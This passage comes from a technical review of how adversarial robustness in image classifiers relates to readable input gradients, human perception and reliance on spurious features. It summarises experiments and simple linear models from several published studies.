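Without a penalty, every value of b fits the data equally well, so b keeps its initial value. With any positive λ, the best values are b = 0 and a = 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.1, a is still 0.91, but at λ = 1 it is 0.5, and the model responds only half as strongly to the difference between the classes. A weak penalty therefore removes the off-manifold response, and a strong one also weakens the response needed for the task.

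For deep networks, the argument assumes that training can adjust the two parts of the gradient separately. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved this. The argument is also inexact where the signal manifold is smaller than the data manifold, because it does not explain why a model would ignore natural changes in the background.

Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget works similarly in a linear model, since the attack reduces the margin by ε times the ordinary length of the weight vector. An ℓ∞ attack reduces it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can favour an off-manifold gradient. Suppose the data vary along the direction (0.8, 0.6). The weights (0.8, 0.6) and (1.25, 0) respond equally to that variation, but their absolute sums are 1.4 and 1.25. Training against the ℓ∞ attack therefore favours (1.25, 0), even though 36% of its squared length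 lies off the manifold. The explanation fits ℓ2 training better, which is the kind Srinivas and colleagues used for their own models.

### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient-norm regularisation, with random noise as in randomized smoothing, and with ℓ2 adversarial training. They varied the strength of each method and repeated the training with ten random seeds. They also trained networks with a penalty on how much noise changes the output.

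They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, in this case 128, and then reconstructs it. This gave each image a 128-dimensional tangent space. They then perturbed images along that space or at right angles to it and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

They also needed to measure how sensible a gradient looks. Nobody has the Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs, so they compared each gradient with the score, ∇log p(x), which points towards more probable images. They used a diffusion model to estimate the score as (D(x, σ) − x)/σ², where D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of an image x with noise level σ. They measured the resemblance with LPIPS, which compares the activations of AlexNet, an older image classifier, on two pictures and agrees well with human judgements of similarity.

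With little or no regularisation, networks responded more strongly to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold changes. Stronger regularisation steadily reduced the off-manifold response while the on-manifold response stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength the on-manifold response fell too, and clean accuracy fell steeply with it. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold response | On-manifold response | Clean accuracy | Resemblance of gradient to score |
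|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Nearly normal | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Declining |

All the methods showed this pattern. On ImageNet-64, a set of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, adversarial training also made the gradients resemble the score more at first and then less. On full-size ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues used existing robust models and found the same initial increase in resemblance.

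The joint fall in accuracy and on-manifold response is good evidence for their account, because the penalty argument predicts it. This fall also fits the bird-locating test of Aggarwal and colleagues, in which the smallest training budget gave better heat maps than the largest. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that robustness benchmarks should distinguish between on-manifold and off-manifold changes, and that a model should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier. A model that ignored on-manifold changes altogether could not tell classes apart.

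A separate experiment tested the distractor claim on a dataset modelled on BlockMNIST, with the letter A in place of the uninformative block. Noise was added to only the digit or only the letter. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. The test is direct, but a letter that never changes is much easier to ignore than a changing background such as a street.

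### What the measurements stand in for

Most of this evidence relies on substitutes for the quantities in the theory. For example, the definition uses noise spread over all 3,072 dimensions, of which 128 lie in the estimated tangent space and 2,944 lie off it, but the experiment compares on- and off-manifold perturbations of equal length. For a short perturbation of length r in a random direction within an m-dimensional space, the mean squared change in the output is r²/m times the squared length of the gradient's component in that space. If on- and off-manifold perturbations of equal length have equal effects, the off-manifold component g_off has 2,944/128 = 23 times the squared length of the on-manifold component g_on, so about 96% of the gradient's squared length lies off the manifold.

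An on-manifold perturbation would have to change the output nearly five times as much as an off-manifold one for the off-manifold share of the gradient to fall to one half. A model that responds slightly more to on-manifold changes has improved, but its gradient may still be mostly off-manifold. The result also depends on how well the autoencoder captures natural variation and on the choice of 128 dimensions.

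The score is an imperfect substitute for the best classifier's gradient because it reflects what would make the whole picture more probable, including the background. In the cat example, the score at the background pixel is 0.7, while the best classifier's gradient there is zero. A close match with the score therefore suggests that a gradient follows natural image structure, but does not confirm that it lies on the narrower signal manifold. Srinivas and colleagues also chose the diffusion model's noise levels to give the best-looking scores. They did so before running the comparison, which limits the room for bias, but the target still depended partly on visual judgment.

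### Distance to the decision boundary

An earlier account starts from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured robustness as the distance from an image to the nearest boundary. For a linear classifier with weights w and no constant term, this distance is

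|x·w| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the weights. An image (4, 3) lies 3 units from the boundary if the weights point along (0, 1), 4 units if they point along (1, 0), and 5 units if they point along (4, 3) itself. The most robust weights for an image are therefore the ones that look like it, and the weights of a linear model are its gradient.

Etmann and colleagues measure alignment in any network with the expression on the left, replacing w with the gradient g. In networks built from ReLU units, the score is x·g plus a contribution from the network's constant terms. They proved that a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary cannot exceed the alignment of the relevant gradient plus a correction for those terms. Alignment can therefore grow with robustness, but it doesn't have to, because the correction could grow instead.

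They tested the idea with gradient penalties rather than adversarial training, using 16 small networks on MNIST and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths. On ImageNet, models with a greater median distance to the decision boundary had higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose and then levelled off.

The relation was much weaker for individual images. In an MNIST model, images farther from the boundary had more closely aligned gradients, but Etmann and colleagues saw no correlation in an ImageNet model. They attribute this to the network being far from linear. An engineer therefore cannot infer from a clear gradient map for one photograph that its prediction is hard to change.

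Their measure of alignment also depends on how the pixels are coded. Subtracting a constant from every pixel changes the alignment, even if the network's biases are adjusted to keep all its predictions the same. The measure also scores gradients higher for resembling the photograph itself, whereas the manifold account concerns gradients that resemble a natural change to the photograph.

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, relate the gradient's off-manifold component to the angle between the decision boundary and the manifold. The gradient of the loss is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so an off-manifold component means that the boundary is tilted away from a right angle to the manifold. The tilt is about 18 degrees for the gradient (3, 1) from the two-dimensional case, and about 6 degrees for (3, 0.3). They conjecture that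 standard training leaves the boundary tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary, where it can pass very close to the images, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. When they trained small networks to separate two clouds of points, adversarial training had this effect, and training against stronger attacks removed more of the tilt.

For real images, they attacked standard and robust networks and measured the distance between each attacked image and its reconstruction by an autoencoder-like image generator. On MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance was smaller for robust networks and shrank further with stronger training. This supports the idea that robust gradients lie nearer the manifold, but reconstruction error is again a substitute for true distance, and the attacks were far larger than the small changes that a gradient describes.

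Kim and colleagues also found a trade-off on CIFAR-10, where models trained against stronger attacks generally had better gradient maps but lower clean accuracy. They scored the maps with ROAR and with a variant that removes the least important pixels instead of the most important. The exception was the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained models when scored with the variant. Gradients from ℓ∞ training were sparse and broken up, while those from ℓ2 training were smoother, as the linear example with (1.25, 0) would suggest.

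The three regimes imply a less regular trade-off, in which the first gains in alignment reduce accuracy only slightly and excessive robust training worsens both. The two results do not directly conflict, because retraining scores and resemblance to a diffusion model's score measure different things. Kim and colleagues also used a small network that reached only 73.6% accuracy under standard training, so their trade-off may not hold for larger networks.

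These accounts describe how models behave near real images. Farther away, even robust models behave quite differently from people, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned a class more than 90% probability. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real images of a class varied along about 10. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions, but even the most robust network's regions had far more dimensions than real images do. So a model's gradient can follow natural structure at a photograph even though the model confidently labels vast numbers of meaningless images elsewhere.

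### Classifiers as energy functions

Other explanations treat a classifier as a hidden model of the images themselves. In an energy-based model, a low energy means a high probability. A network's logits are the scores it produces before converting them into probabilities. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) define the energy of an image with a label, E(x, y), as minus the logit of that label, and the energy of the image alone as E(x) = −log Σₖ exp fₖ(x), where fₖ(x) is the logit of label k. The cross-entropy loss then equals E(x, y) − E(x).

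On this reading, an attack finds a high-energy point near a real image, and training lowers the energy there. Repeating this produces a flat, low-energy region around the real images, so a search that follows the gradient downhill tends to end near a realistic image. In a standard network, the low-energy region lies away from the real image, and the search misses that image. Zhu and colleagues tracked the energy E(x, y) over 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that attacks raised it and updates lowered it again.

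They also trained ordinary classifiers on noisy images. With a noise level of 24/255, following the gradient produced recognisable cars, birds and ships, while at 8/255 the objects were hard to make out. They argue that random noise also finds high-energy points, but inefficiently, so the noise has to be larger. When they redesigned adversarial training to act on E(x, y) directly, the Inception Score of the generated images rose from 7.50 to 8.80. Korst and Asadulaev (2022) likewise reported in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* that combining adversarial and energy-based training produced better CIFAR-10 images than either a robust classifier or an energy-based model alone.

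### The logit-shift objection

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out a problem for any explanation that relies on logits. A network's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 7 and 5. Adding the same function of the image, h(x), to every logit therefore wouldn't change any prediction. But it would change the gradient of each logit by ∇h, which could have any pattern, such as the outline of a bicycle that isn't in the photograph.

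This change does not affect the gradient of the loss, because h cancels. Tsipras and colleagues plotted loss gradients, and Shah and colleagues found similar results with either kind of gradient, so a shared shift cannot explain the basic difference between standard and robust models.

Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves a classifier's predictions unchanged but can change the logits' gradients. This affects the comparison with diffusion models because Srinivas and colleagues took gradients of the logits, before their conversion to probabilities. For their main CIFAR-10 results, they summed the gradients of all ten logits, and a shared shift can change that sum freely. They found the same pattern using only the predicted class's logit, but that logit also contains any shared shift. The resemblance they measured holds for the networks they trained, but other networks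 with identical predictions could lack it.

The energy account has the same gap. Adding h to every logit lowers E(x, y) and E(x) by the same amount, so the loss does not change, even under attack. Adversarial training therefore cannot by itself determine the low, flat region in E(x, y), whose shape must also depend on the network's architecture and the details of training. In Zhu and colleagues' own measurements, weight updates sometimes raised E(x) and sometimes lowered it, which is consistent with this.

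A model's behaviour does not fully determine its loss gradients either. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a fine ripple to the loss can change its gradient greatly while barely changing its value. A ripple of height 0.001 that oscillates fast enough could change the loss's derivative with respect to a pixel by 10. It would raise the worst-case loss by at most 0.001, so adversarial training would hardly discourage it. Robustness within a perturbation budget therefore does not guarantee a readable gradient at any single image. The equality between off-manifold robustness and gradient alignment still holds, but only because it concerns vanishingly small noise.

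Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients look structured when the image density implied by the logits resembles that of the real data. If so, score matching, a penalty that pulls the model's implied score towards that of the data, should improve the gradients, and reversing the penalty should make them worse. They tested both on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, along with gradient-norm regularisation. To judge the implied density, they generated images by following each model's gradient and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

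| Training | Clean accuracy | Separate classifier's accuracy on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient maps followed broadly the same pattern, and the reversed penalty gave the noisiest maps. Gradient-norm regularisation produced the most recognisable images even though its objective did not involve image density, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why. A possible reason, from the later manifold argument, is that a uniform penalty on the gradient mostly removes its off-manifold part.

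They then used the gradients of all four models to choose which pixels to remove from the inputs of the same standard network. The gradients of the regularised and score-matched models identified the pixels that were unimportant to the standard network better than its own gradients did. A gradient map can therefore do well on such a test because it shows where images carry information, even if it comes from a different model.

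## Do aligned gradients make a model robust or its vision human-like?

The evidence so far is that robustness leads to readable gradients. If the reverse were also true, developers could make a model robust by training it to have readable gradients, and could check its robustness by looking at them. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested the reverse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by rewarding aligned gradients without any adversarial training.

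### Training for the gradient alone

Ganz and colleagues trained networks only on unaltered images. They added a term to the usual cross-entropy loss (CE) for the direction of the input gradients:

L = CE(f(x), y) + λ Σₜ [1 − cos(∇ₓfₜ(x), g(x, t))]

In this formula, fₜ is the logit of class t, and g(x, t) is a target gradient, which points in a direction that should make the image x look more like class t. The sum covers every class, so each CIFAR-10 image needs ten target gradients. The cosine depends only on the angle between a gradient and its target, so gradients of (3, 1) and (30, 10) both have a cosine of 0.95 with a target of (1, 0). Gradient-norm regularisation instead penalises a gradient's length, whatever its direction.

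The targets could not come from a robust model, because the new network might then have copied its robustness. The simplest targets subtract x from a picture that represents class t. This can be one arbitrary training image of the class, the average of all its training images, or the one most similar to x. Ganz and colleagues also derived targets from a diffusion model, using Bayes' rule:

∇log p(t | x) = ∇log p(x | t) − ∇log p(x)

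A diffusion model trained with class labels can estimate both terms on the right for noisy copies of an image. With very little noise the two terms almost cancel, and with a lot of noise the result depends little on the image, so the researchers chose medium levels. The left side is the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier, so these targets approximate the gradient that the manifold account predicts for a good robust model.

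A small synthetic dataset shows how gradients that point in the right direction can make a model robust. Its points form clusters along a line in the plane. The clusters alternate between two classes, and neighbouring centres are about 45 units apart. A decision boundary that crosses the line at a right angle halfway between two clusters is about 22 units from each centre, out of reach of an attacker who can move a point at most 15 units in ℓ2 distance. A slanted boundary can pass much closer to the centres. A standard network and one trained with nearest-neighbour targets both classified every clean test point correctly. Under attack, accuracy fell to 0% for the standard network and 75.5% for the network trained with nearest-neighbour targets.

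On CIFAR-10, Ganz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | One-image targets | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| ResNet-18 | Diffusion targets | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
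| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Transformer | Standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Transformer | One-image targets | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| Transformer | Diffusion targets | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
| Transformer | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
| Transformer | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

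Training for aligned gradients clearly made both networks more robust. It also reduced the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by about 15 points, more than adversarial training did. The transformer gained clean accuracy, which Ganz and colleagues attribute to the extra loss term usefully constraining a flexible network trained on little data.

The method did especially well on STL, which has only 5,000 training images. With diffusion targets, a ResNet-18 reached 74.79% clean accuracy and 43.53% under an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255, compared with 54.90% and 28.30% for ℓ∞ adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the method roughly matched ℓ2 adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it raised accuracy under an ℓ2 attack from 2.37% to 25.21%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.19% to 57.40%. VGG and MLP-Mixer networks also became much more robust on CIFAR-10.

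A larger λ made the gradients look better and the model more robust. Ganz and colleagues also added the term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and attacked images. This raised robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 43.54% to 45.78% and clean accuracy from 83.04% to 84.59%.

It is less clear which property of the targets produces the robustness. Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye, and a target that points towards one arbitrary picture of a truck only crudely captures what makes something look like a truck. Training with such targets still gave the ResNet-18 46.63% robust accuracy under ℓ2. Much of the gain may therefore come from replacing a noisy gradient with one made of broad, consistent patches, whether or not those patches mean anything to people. Training towards equally smooth but meaningless targets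 would help to show whether the meaning matters. The quality of the targets did matter for the transformer, which reached only 15.47% with the crude ones.

### A defence with readable gradients and little robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, hypothesised that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret. Their network receives several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. Without adversarial training, it scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Following its gradients also produced recognisable pictures of the target classes.

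Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence from its public code and tested it with attacks suited to its design. The defence kept less than a fifth of the robust accuracy that AutoAttack had measured on CIFAR-10, and less than a third on CIFAR-100. Its gradients were still highly aligned with human perception. Zhang and colleagues also mention ME-Net, an earlier defence with interpretable gradients but only modest robustness.

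Their first report overstated the failure because a programming error let perturbations far exceed the budget. The figures above come from the corrected report. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, documented the error and reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. Even if that result holds, it could be less than half of the original 48%.

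The way a search builds a picture can also make it readable. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that a perturbation built from patterns at several resolutions looks meaningful by default, and they used this to generate images from ordinary pretrained classifiers. Pictures made this way are not evidence that the classifier is robust.

This does not contradict the results of Ganz and colleagues. Their networks have no random components, so AutoAttack is a more dependable test of them than of the ensemble. Whether aligned gradients bring robustness can depend on how they are produced, and a developer can't tell whether a model is robust by looking at its gradients.

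### Changing what people see

Researchers who measure robust accuracy assume that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's true class. Fort questions this assumption. He showed a lecture audience two CIFAR-100 images that had fooled the ensemble at 8/255 and gave them a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Two images in a lecture are weak evidence, but researchers have also studied the effect in controlled experiments.

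In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed image perturbations with standard and robust ResNet-50 networks and tested them on 119 people recruited online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a blank screen, and then chose among nine animal categories such as dog, bird and crab. The largest ℓ2 budget in the main comparison was 30, which is a change of about 20 brightness levels per value if spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values. This is much larger than the usual budgets in robustness tests but small compared with the distance between two typical ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. Random noise of this size does not disturb human recognition.

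Perturbations from the standard network barely affected people's answers. With perturbations from a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When Gaziv and colleagues targeted a specific category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target category within the same budget had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

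Perturbations still had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as those of a second robust network. Raising the training budget from 1 to 3 produced perturbations that affected people more, but raising it to 10 gave no further improvement. A moderate amount of robust training gave the best results, as it did for resemblance to a diffusion model's score.

This is much stronger evidence of human likeness than a researcher's opinion of a gradient map, because it measures what people report seeing. It shows that robust networks and people are sensitive to some of the same changes, but not that they rely on the same evidence in an unaltered photograph. People also had to choose one of nine animals, so they might have chosen "bird" for an odd picture with a hint of feathers even if nobody would otherwise call it a bird.

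Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, likewise found that images that fool the best robust networks often fool people. They argue that making networks more human-like will therefore not solve the problem of adversarial examples. Their finding also makes the last few points of robust accuracy harder to interpret. If a perturbed image of a frog looks like a bird to people, the benchmark still counts "bird" as a mistake, and a network can avoid that mistake only by ignoring a change that people notice.

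### Where the perturbations fall

Another way to compare networks with people is to check whether an attack changes the parts of an image that people use. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) did this for 283 networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the network's answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between the perturbation and a ClickMe map, which records the parts of an object that help people recognise it, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels.

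More accurate networks tolerated larger perturbations, with a correlation of 0.70 between ImageNet accuracy and tolerance. But the perturbations that fooled them matched the human maps less well, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and match. The most accurate network, at 89.57%, had an average match of −0.15, compared with 0.38 for a network with 78.98% accuracy. The negative value means that the most accurate network's perturbations tended to avoid the regions that people use.

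Image size may explain part of the increase in tolerance. Linsley and colleagues prepared the photographs by each network's procedure, and the most accurate network takes images of 336 by 336 pixels instead of the common 224 by 224. Changing every pixel by the same amount gives a perturbation whose ℓ2 length is 1.5 times as large at the higher resolution. The researchers also used only three attack steps per search, so a stronger attack might have found smaller perturbations. Neither problem would obviously explain the poorer match with human maps.

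They then tried harmonization, which adds a term to the training loss that pulls a network's gradient map towards the ClickMe map at several scales. Unlike Ganz and colleagues' targets, a ClickMe map specifies only where the important parts are, not how each pixel should change. A harmonized ResNet-50 was 14% more accurate on ImageNet than an adversarially trained one, but it tolerated smaller perturbations, with an average length of 14.69 compared with 23.95. The perturbations that fooled harmonized networks matched the human maps better than those for any other network. Those that fooled adversarially trained networks changed the surroundings at least as much as the object.

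In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 ICLR workshop paper, Feng, Linsley and colleagues reached similar conclusions. Adversarial training and harmonization both increased tolerance and brought perturbations closer to the features people use, but only harmonization preserved ImageNet accuracy.

Harmonized networks have an advantage on this measure because they trained on ClickMe maps for other images. The measure also depends only on where a perturbation falls. Linsley and colleagues expect an attack on a monkey's face to confuse people as well as the network, but an attack could cover the face with static that people easily ignore. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment tests the effect on people directly, so repeating it with harmonized networks would be more informative.

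### Similarity to human and animal vision

Representational alignment means similarity between a model's internal processing and biological vision. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) looked for a link between this alignment and robustness in 118 existing models. They took scores from 106 benchmarks in Brain-Score, a library that compares models with primate brain recordings and human behaviour, and also tests them on engineering tasks such as recognising distorted images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

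Average scores predicted robustness poorly. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy between models (a correlation of about 0.36). Similarity to human behaviour explained about 7%, and the relation was statistically significant only at the smallest budget. Scores on the engineering tasks explained up to 27%. Individual benchmarks differed widely, and many of the behavioural ones correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets. The six benchmarks with the strongest positive correlations all concerned texture, including tests of whether a model classifies an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict.

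Hoak and colleagues kept the budgets small so that the models' scores would differ, since most models without robust training score near zero at 4/255. The ranking could change at larger budgets. They left out seven models with a first stage modelled on the primate visual cortex because AutoAttack could not run on them.

A weak correlation across existing models does not rule out a benefit from making a particular model more brain-like. In a conference abstract, Shao, Ren and colleagues cite recent work in which aligning networks with human neural representations improved robustness, and ask whether the gain comes from a preference for coarse image structure over fine detail. If it does, a simple filter that reduces fine detail might produce some of the same gain, and similarity to the brain would matter less than it first appears.

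### Far from real images

Most of these experiments start from photographs, which make up a tiny part of all possible inputs. Salvatore and colleagues used their searches from random noise to study the rest. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. Each search stops as soon as it enters this set, so it provides one sample of the set.

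They estimated the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal directions:

d = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

Two equal variances give a participation ratio of 2, while variances of 1 and 0.1 give about 1.2. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, which tend to be nearly equal in a high-dimensional set. With a limited number of samples, it gives only a lower bound. The participation ratio gave about 3,060 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real images of a class. The neighbour estimates were at least 500 and about 20, respectively.

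Salvatore and colleagues propose that this difference causes adversarial examples. They model the manifold as an ellipsoid of dimension d and effective radius R, placed at random among images with D pixel values. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, and each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 510 when d is 10 but only 2 when d is 3,060. A set that extends in nearly every direction is close to almost any image, so a small perturbation can move the image into it.

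As predicted, the more robust of the 18 networks had lower-dimensional manifolds that were also farther from random images. The squared distance ranged from nearly zero to about 600. Distances from photographs followed the same pattern, and further tests on ImageNet gave similar results.

These results are weaker evidence of a cause than they might seem. If a network's output is continuous, every input just inside the manifold is surrounded by others that are also inside it, so the manifold strictly has all 3,072 dimensions for both robust and standard networks. The dimension estimates instead measure how widely the samples spread. For a standard network, the search stops after a tiny change to the starting noise, so the samples keep nearly all of the noise's variation. The short distance and the high measured dimension are therefore largely the same finding. The experiments still show that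 a standard network will confidently assign a class to an input very close to almost any random image.

Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. Most of their samples looked like noise, and the main directions in which the samples varied matched those of real images little better than chance. The samples also contained too much fine detail. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and these classes had some of its lowest-dimensional manifolds. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, no class had recognisable samples, although far less robust networks have readable gradients on photographs.

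The 90% threshold probably makes robust networks look better than they should, because they typically give only 60% to 70% probability to photographs they classify correctly. With a lower threshold, the search would stop sooner and closer to the starting noise. The problem also extends beyond ordinary classifiers to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For CLIP, the participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was just as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

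Gaziv and colleagues also started some of their searches from random noise, and people then chose the intended animal about 70% of the time, although the pictures were unconvincing for some classes. The contrast may arise because Salvatore and colleagues stopped as soon as the network was confident, while Gaziv and colleagues continued until they had used the full budget. A robust network's gradient can thus lead towards a recognisable animal that appears long after the network becomes confident.

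Adversarial training does little to prevent this because it covers only inputs very close to the training images. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, a model trained on CIFAR-10 sees inputs up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from each image, while a random noise image is typically at least 16 away from any photograph. Aligned gradients on photographs are therefore evidence of how a model responds to changes in those photographs, sometimes even quite large ones. They provide almost no evidence of how it responds to static from a failing camera sensor, which it might confidently label as a pedestrian or an empty road.

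## When do robust models rely on the wrong features in complex scenes?

An input gradient that is easy to read and faithful to the model can still show that the model uses the wrong part of the scene. If a classifier recognises ships by the water around them, an accurate map of its evidence will highlight the water. Researchers distinguish core features, such as a ship's hull, which determine the true label, from spurious features, such as the water, which only tend to accompany it.

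Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, catalogued spurious features in an adversarially trained network. For each of ImageNet's thousand classes, they took the five components of the network's representation that best predicted the class. Five online workers looked at photographs that strongly activated each component, heat maps, and images altered to amplify it. They then judged whether the component responded to the object itself (a core feature) or to a separate object or the background (a spurious feature). Including annotations from an earlier study, the majority judged 630 of the 5,000 class-component pairs spurious. At least one of the five components was spurious for 357 classes, and all five were for 15 classes. One component that seems to respond to mountains is core for volcanoes and valleys but spurious for marmots, skis and Alpine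 ibex.

The workers could make these judgements because a robust network's features are easy to recognise. This made the mistakes easier to find but did not prevent them.

### Core and spurious features in a linear model

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed that adversarial training can increase a model's use of spurious features. Some researchers have blamed adversarial examples on these features, which would suggest the opposite effect. The paper analysed a linear model that predicts a number from normally distributed features. The true rule gives weight only to the core features, so the spurious ones add no information once the model has the core ones.

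As in the earlier linear models, an attacker with budget ε can move the prediction θ·x by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where the norm ‖θ‖_q is the length of the weight vector for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack. For an ℓ1 attack, which limits the total of all changes, it is the largest absolute weight. The attacker pushes the prediction further from the truth, so an error of r grows to |r| + ε‖θ‖_q. Squaring this and averaging over the data gives the worst-case loss. The errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_θ, so |r| averages c₁σ_θ, where c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80. The result is

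L(θ) = (1 − c₁²)σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Without an attacker, the loss reduces to the ordinary squared error σ_θ², and the best weights ignore the spurious features. The loss under attack also falls as ‖θ‖_q shrinks, and using spurious features can sometimes make this norm smaller.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value. Models with weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then make identical predictions, but the ℓ2 norm of the weights is 1 in the first and 0.71 in the second. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move the first model's prediction by 0.5 but the second's by only 0.35, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full ε at once, and the absolute weights sum to 1 in both models, so splitting the weight doesn't help against this attacker.

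However, training against an ℓ∞ attacker favours the spurious feature if it has a larger scale than the core feature. If it is always three times the core feature, for example, a weight of one third on it alone gives the same predictions, and the sum of the absolute weights falls to 0.33. Similarly, in the earlier linear classifier, training kept a feature if its value was large compared with ε.

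Spurious features usually match core features imperfectly, so using them raises the ordinary error. Suppose both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and y equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula gives these losses for two sets of weights:

| Weights (core, spurious) | No attack | ℓ2, ε = 0.1 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
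| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.276 | 0.375 |

At the small ℓ2 budget, relying on the core feature alone is better. At the large one, spreading the weight across features reduces the damage from the attack by more than it adds to the ordinary error. Under the ℓ∞ attack, spreading the weight only increases the loss.

Using the spurious feature causes errors when the correlation breaks. If the core feature is 2 but the spurious one is −2, the model with weights (0.5, 0.5) predicts 0 instead of 2. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi broke the correlations at random and compared models trained on all five features with models trained on the core features alone. In every comparison, the change hurt the performance of the five-feature models more, even when they had started with a lower loss.

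The theory treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, which is more realistic when the spurious feature is the background than when it is the object's colour. It also assumes a linear model and effectively unlimited data, so deep networks may behave differently.

### Tests on robust networks

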